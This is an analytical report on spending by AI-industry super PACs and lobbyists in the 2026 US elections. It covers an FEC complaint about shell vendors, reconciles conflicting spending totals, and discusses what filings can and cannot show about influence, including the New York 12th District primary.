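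Leading the Future also spends on state politics. Its first-quarter report lists $3 million given to American Mission Florida, a state committee, on 4 March 2026. Researchers have to search Florida's database to see how the committee spent the money. Campaign Legal Center searched it and found no other contributor to the committee, which supported Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor. White's tracker doesn't cover state races.

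### The complaint about two Delaware companies

The FEC's records should also show which companies a committee pays. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter election money rules, filed a complaint on 5 May 2026 alleging that Think Big and American Mission had hidden this information.

A political committee must report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. It doesn't always have to report the subcontractors its vendors pay. In a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's campaign, the FEC allowed the committee to list only its media company, because the company was separate from the committee, negotiated at arm's length and expected to have other clients. In later cases, the FEC required committees to name the final recipient when a vendor lacked that independence or simply passed the money on.

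Think Big had paid $6.5 million, or 96.8 percent of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had paid 94.4 percent of its spending to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. The complaint gives two figures for the payments to Summit Ridge, $4,152,882 and $4,123,003, but only the lower one equals 94.4 percent of American Mission's spending.

Campaign Legal Center alleges that the two companies are shells that pass money to the real vendors. Both were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and use mail centres in Nevada as addresses. Neither has a website, and the complaint identifies no clients outside the Leading the Future network. The super PACs reported paying them for an unusually wide range of services, from polling and television advertising to text messages and bank fees.

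This is good circumstantial evidence that the companies are not ordinary vendors, but it doesn't prove the allegation. The complaint concedes that public records don't show whether either company has its own officers or employees, and it doesn't identify any subcontractor they paid. The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they comply with campaign finance law, according to an abstract of *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026).

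The law is also in dispute. Three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar earlier complaint against MAGA PAC, partly because they thought the duty to name subcontractors applies only when a vendor is "merely a conduit". Under that reading, Think Big and American Mission might have a defence if their vendors did some of the work themselves. The Campaign Legal Center rejects this reading and noted in its complaint that the dismissal was still being litigated.

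The FEC first decides whether there is "reason to believe" that someone broke the law. A yes would open an investigation, but it would not mean the FEC had found that the super PACs broke the law. The complaint was apparently still undecided on 29 October 2026, when *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of an investigation by The Intercept, described it as a watchdog's allegation. By then, the network had reportedly sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. The FEC keeps open cases confidential, so the lack of an announcement is little evidence of the likely outcome.

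The practice may not be specific to AI. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes similar complaints against another super PAC and a Texas candidate's committees. Such payments make it hard for researchers to find out who produced the advertisements. They also hide whether the same vendors worked for a candidate, which could be a sign of illegal coordination.

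### Comparing the trackers

Transformer and White both take their data from the FEC. Transformer's tracker covers AI-focused super PACs and sorts their spending into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". White's covers both AI and cryptocurrency, and it includes gifts that companies and executives make directly to candidates. White's tracker is more useful for finding donors and strategists that the two industries share, but its overall totals include cryptocurrency money.

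The trackers also report money from the same filings differently. Transformer puts Leading the Future's receipts at $75.54 million, while Citation Needed puts them at $75.1 million. The difference is the roughly $436,000 in bank interest that the committee earned up to March 2026. Transformer attributes $25 million each to Andreessen and Horowitz, while White's site attributes $50 million to their firm, although its list of top donors names the two men.

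Both sites update automatically. Transformer collects new filings every six hours and replaces amended reports, according to its *About This Tracker*. Errors are still possible. White's page shows no cash remaining for the network in December, but Bot Mutiny reports $34 million in October, so the zero probably means missing data. Both trackers are good places to start, but researchers should check important figures against the filings.

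### Totals for the whole election cycle

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections differ mainly because they count different things.

| Total | Date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $37.6 million | Early December 2026 | Independent expenditures by Leading the Future's network | Citation Needed |
| $50.7 million | Primaries, reported 29 October 2026 | Spending by Leading the Future's and Public First's networks | The Intercept |
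| Over $180 million | 29 September 2026 | Gifts from AI developers and key individuals to super PACs and nonprofits | Campaign Legal Center |
| Over $321 million | May 2026 | Money raised by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs | The Nation |

The Intercept's figure comes from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and the last figure comes from a review of FEC filings in The Nation. The $180 million comes from *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a Campaign Legal Center case study that includes gifts to groups that don't disclose their donors. Donations to Leading the Future's three main super PACs and Anthropic's $40 million account for about $116 million of it. The rest may come from other gifts, but if Campaign Legal Center counted Andreessen Horowitz's money as it did in its complaint, it counted $50 million twice.

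Two other totals in circulation are over $65 million by 26 July and $79 million across 68 seats by November. The July total must cover more committees or more kinds of spending than Sledge's $50.7 million, because it is larger even though some primaries took place after July.

The November figure also looks too large for the two networks alone. Leading the Future's network spent $37.6 million on independent expenditures. Public First's super PACs had received about $28 million by early November, including roughly $4 million from individuals. Even if Public First's super PACs had spent all of it, the two networks together would have spent about $66 million. The other $13 million probably came from other groups, or from donations too recent to appear in the filings.

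## What the filings show about policy positions and influence

People who use lobbying and election filings often conflate four claims: that an organisation cared about an issue, that it took a side, that officials gave it access, and that it changed the outcome. Each claim needs different evidence, and an LD-2 report by itself supports only the first.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What federal filings contribute |
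|---|---|---|
| It cared about the issue | A record of time or money spent on it | Issue codes and free text on the LD-2 |
| It took a side | Its own words in letters, testimony, statements or advertisements | The candidates it backed, but not its reasons |
| It gained access | Calendars, visitor logs or accounts from people at the meeting | The chambers and agencies contacted, but no meetings |
| It changed the outcome | A credible estimate of what would have happened otherwise | Dates and amounts to set beside events |

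Access is especially hard to document in Congress. An email to a Senate aide counts as a lobbying contact even if the aide never replies. The public can request agency officials' calendars under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act does not apply to Congress. Researchers therefore have to rely on the few members who publish their calendars.

### Subjects in the 2026 filings

The free text on LD-2 reports is good evidence of which policy issues concerned a company. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic listed defence procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", according to Axios. It was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over the limits it placed on military use of its models. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure. Meta's subjects included AI, privacy, encryption, cross-border data flows and children's online safety. Gold reported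 that by the third quarter, the AI labs were also lobbying on antitrust.

These lists don't show what the companies asked for. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls in the first quarter, but Anthropic has publicly called for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Nvidia has argued for looser ones. OpenAI's copyright entry is easier to interpret alongside its March 2025 letter to the White House, in which it asked the government to protect AI companies' freedom to train on copyrighted work. The record labels lobbying against that position also list copyright. "Antitrust" is even more ambiguous, because a lab might want legal cover to cooperate with its rivals on safety, or government action against a larger competitor.

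### Preemption

The longest-running dispute in these filings is over preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state AI rules. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version made states choose between regulating AI and receiving certain broadband funds. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the provision, voted to remove it.

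Eight large technology and AI companies spent a combined $36 million on federal lobbying, on all subjects, in the first half of 2025, according to Issue One's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes*. Issue One described the episode as a sign of the industry's "escalating political muscle", although the industry lost. The provision's passage in the House is some evidence that the industry influenced the agenda, but many Republicans had their own reasons to want it.

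AI companies took different sides on the moratorium. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that it would be very hard to comply with 50 different sets of rules. A month later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued against the moratorium in the *New York Times*, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". An LD-2 entry that mentioned the moratorium would not show whether the company supported or opposed it.

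In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Because an executive order can't repeal state laws, it told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the department considered too burdensome. It also called for legislation. The order gave supporters of preemption part of what Congress had refused them, but the timing doesn't show that lobbying produced it, and Trump had already publicly called for a single federal standard in July.

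The administration published its framework for AI legislation in March 2026, and lobbyists began to shift their attention from the White House to Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026). Later filings might therefore show more contacts with the House and Senate even if no company changed its position.

### The two networks in their own words

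Leading the Future says it wants regulation, provided it is national. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, described the goal in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) as a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI". In a statement quoted in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, the group called any claim that it opposes regulation "flat wrong". According to Stan's summary in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), the industry argues that 50 separate regimes would slow development and give China an advantage.

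Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that companies can't release powerful models "into the wild with no government concern". His group has fought attempts to override state laws, but he said preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington adopts a "comprehensive federal approach". Both networks could in principle support a federal law that overrides state ones, but they disagree about how strong its rules would have to be.

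New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of advanced AI models, shows why researchers should record which version of a bill a group supported or opposed. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, co-wrote the bill. Before it became law in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. Leading the Future supported the final law. It then spent about $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress, largely because he had pushed for the stricter version, according to CNBC. A researcher using only FEC records would probably conclude that the group opposed the final law.

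Advertisements that discuss policy can help establish a position. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that an early advertisement against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Most advertisements are less useful. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the networks' advertisements often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA" and another that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". The closest the Gober advertisement came to AI policy was a line about technology investment to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Public First's super PACs also tailored their messages to each party's voters. Such advertisements show whom a network wanted to elect, but they are poor evidence of what it wants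 from the winner, because the network may well have chosen them for how well they tested with voters.

### The New York 12th District primary

Bores ran in the 23 June 2026 Democratic primary for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly.

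Published totals for the race vary by millions of dollars.

| Source and date | Against Bores | For Bores | Apparent coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, 22 June | $8.1 million | $10.8 million | One super PAC from each network |
| Rogelberg, 26 June | $8 million | $19 million | Leading the Future and all pro-safety super PACs |
| Sledge, 29 October | $21.3 million for both sides | – | The two networks |
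| Sataua, 4 November | $8.1 million | about $15 million | The two networks |

The highest total, $27 million, comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) and seems to include super PACs outside Public First's network. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) also put support for Bores at nearly $19 million and attributed it to three AI-focused committees. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed three such committees in early June: Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC, You Can Push Back ($1.9 million), and Dream NYC (about $582,000). The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funds You Can Push Back.

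The $21.3 million is harder to reconcile with Sataua's figures because both counts appear to cover the same two networks. Subtracting the $8.1 million spent against Bores leaves $13.2 million from Public First, about $1.8 million less than Sataua reported. Sataua's figure may include money from You Can Push Back, whose early June total was about the size of the gap, or the two counts may have used filings from different dates. The date matters in a race like this one because spending can rise quickly. The anonymous tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* recorded a rise in Jobs and Democracy's spending from $8.33 million to $10.8 million in three days. To settle the question, a researcher could download every independent expenditure report that names Bores, keep only the latest version of each, and add them up by committee.

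These totals do not show that Leading the Future caused Bores's defeat. Its side spent much less than Bores's supporters. According to Rogelberg, Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin has a reason to favour that account, and Bores might have risen anyway as voters got to know him. But Michigan Public also reported before the vote that the spending seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile.

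Even if the network's advertisements caused Bores's defeat, the winner, Lasher, held much the same policy on AI. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues "from either of you".

### The general election

The networks spent little on the contests that would decide control of Congress. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

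That bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Two of the network's super PACs spent $4,801,981 supporting her, and she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews by 46.7 to 51.1 percent. The amount covers the whole cycle, including her primary campaign. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) put the AI money behind her at nearly $4.1 million for the primary runoff and the general election.

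Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", so the money may have hurt Graham. But 2026 was also a bad year for Republicans. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. The races below, taken from Sataua and White, suggest that party mattered more than which AI network helped a candidate.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
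| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Graham (R) | Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,428 for Flint (R) | Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Buckhout (R), in her primary | Davis (D) |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: $259,574 for Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,426 for Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Evans (R) | Rutinel (D) |
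| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Marques (R), in his primary | Figures (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $274,485 for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R) |

Democrats won all six of the listed races in which they had a candidate, whichever network was involved. Ricketts, the only Republican winner, faced an independent. Seven races are too few to rule out an effect of several points in any of them, but nothing in these results suggests that AI money overcame the national trend.

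### Win rates and safe candidates

Super PACs often report their candidates' win rates. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had yet to face voters, according to CNBC. That 96 percent success rate in decided races is limited evidence of the network's influence, because such networks often back incumbents and other favourites.

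The win rate of the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network, on which Leading the Future is modelled, is weak evidence that its spending changed results. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, for a total of 84 wins in 92 races, or 91 percent. If its money had had no effect and it had won half of the competitive races by luck, it would still have won 83 of 92, or 90 percent. Its success rate is much lower when races are weighted by spending, since about half of its $154.5 million backed losing candidates.

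In a strongly Republican district, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, and outside money can matter a great deal there. Fox News reported in April that Leading the Future was backing candidates in three such districts for this reason. One was Aaron Flint in Montana, who won his primary but lost in November, although the seat was considered safe. Researchers should therefore classify each contest separately, using ratings made before the money arrived.

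Readers should also check who compiled a record of wins and losses. After the Illinois primaries in March, Fortune (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency groups had "spent big and lost often", while Leading the Future claimed Illinois among its victories. Fortune was describing two industries together, while Leading the Future based its claim on the candidates it had backed who won. Citation Needed's tracker has a column headed "Goal achieved?", which records whether a supported candidate won or an opposed one lost. By that definition, Bores's defeat counts as a success for Leading the Future whether or not its advertisements changed any votes.

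### Deterrence

Election results would also not show one of the most plausible kinds of influence. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, or quietly accept a weaker one. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that the spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". WYSU (2026) reported that Lasher had co-sponsored the same law but did not attract the same attacks, which suggests that Leading the Future wanted to make an example of the bill's most prominent champion.

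The signal may not have worked. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his state Senate race in June and promised to continue, according to Axios. But legislators who were scared off have reason to keep quiet, so public defiance is much easier to find than retreat. A better test would compare how many AI bills legislators sponsored before and after the attacks on Bores, and check whether those planning to run for Congress pulled back more than their colleagues. Lobbying and FEC filings don't contain this information, but state legislatures' records do.

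### Research on access and policy outcomes

The best evidence that political money buys access comes from an experiment reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016). A liberal advocacy group working with the researchers asked 191 congressional offices to meet with campaign donors about a bill. The group told a random selection of offices that the attendees were donors and described them to the rest only as local constituents. Of the offices told they were donors, 12.5 percent offered a meeting with the member of Congress or chief of staff, compared with 2.4 percent of the other offices. For meetings with senior staff more broadly, the figures were 18.8 and 5.5 percent.

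Because the offices told about the donations were chosen at random, the difference can't be due to donors having friendlier representatives, so it is reasonable to expect that giving helps AI executives get meetings too. The effect may differ in size for them, because the experiment involved ordinary local donors and one group's request, whereas the head of a leading AI company could probably see a senator without giving anything. The experiment also measured only meetings, not what members did afterwards.

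Research on policy outcomes finds a smaller role for money. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues for four years and drew on more than 300 interviews. The researchers chose the issues by picking lobbyists at random from federal lobbying reports and asking what each had worked on most recently. Policy did not change on about six in ten issues. The side with more money won only about half the time, partly because wealthy organisations often opposed each other or allied with poorer ones.

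The study was observational, and a weak link between money and victory doesn't prove that money is powerless. Existing policy may already reflect wealthy groups' earlier wins, and these groups can also win by keeping an issue off the agenda, which a sample of active lobbying would miss. The study also predates super PACs. AI policy is newer and changes faster than most of the 98 issues, so its status quo may be less settled.

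The advantage of defending existing policy probably carries over to AI policy, but it doesn't consistently favour either network. If Congress passes nothing, state AI laws stay in force, which hurts Leading the Future's campaign for a single national framework. The country would also remain without the federal safeguards that Public First wants.
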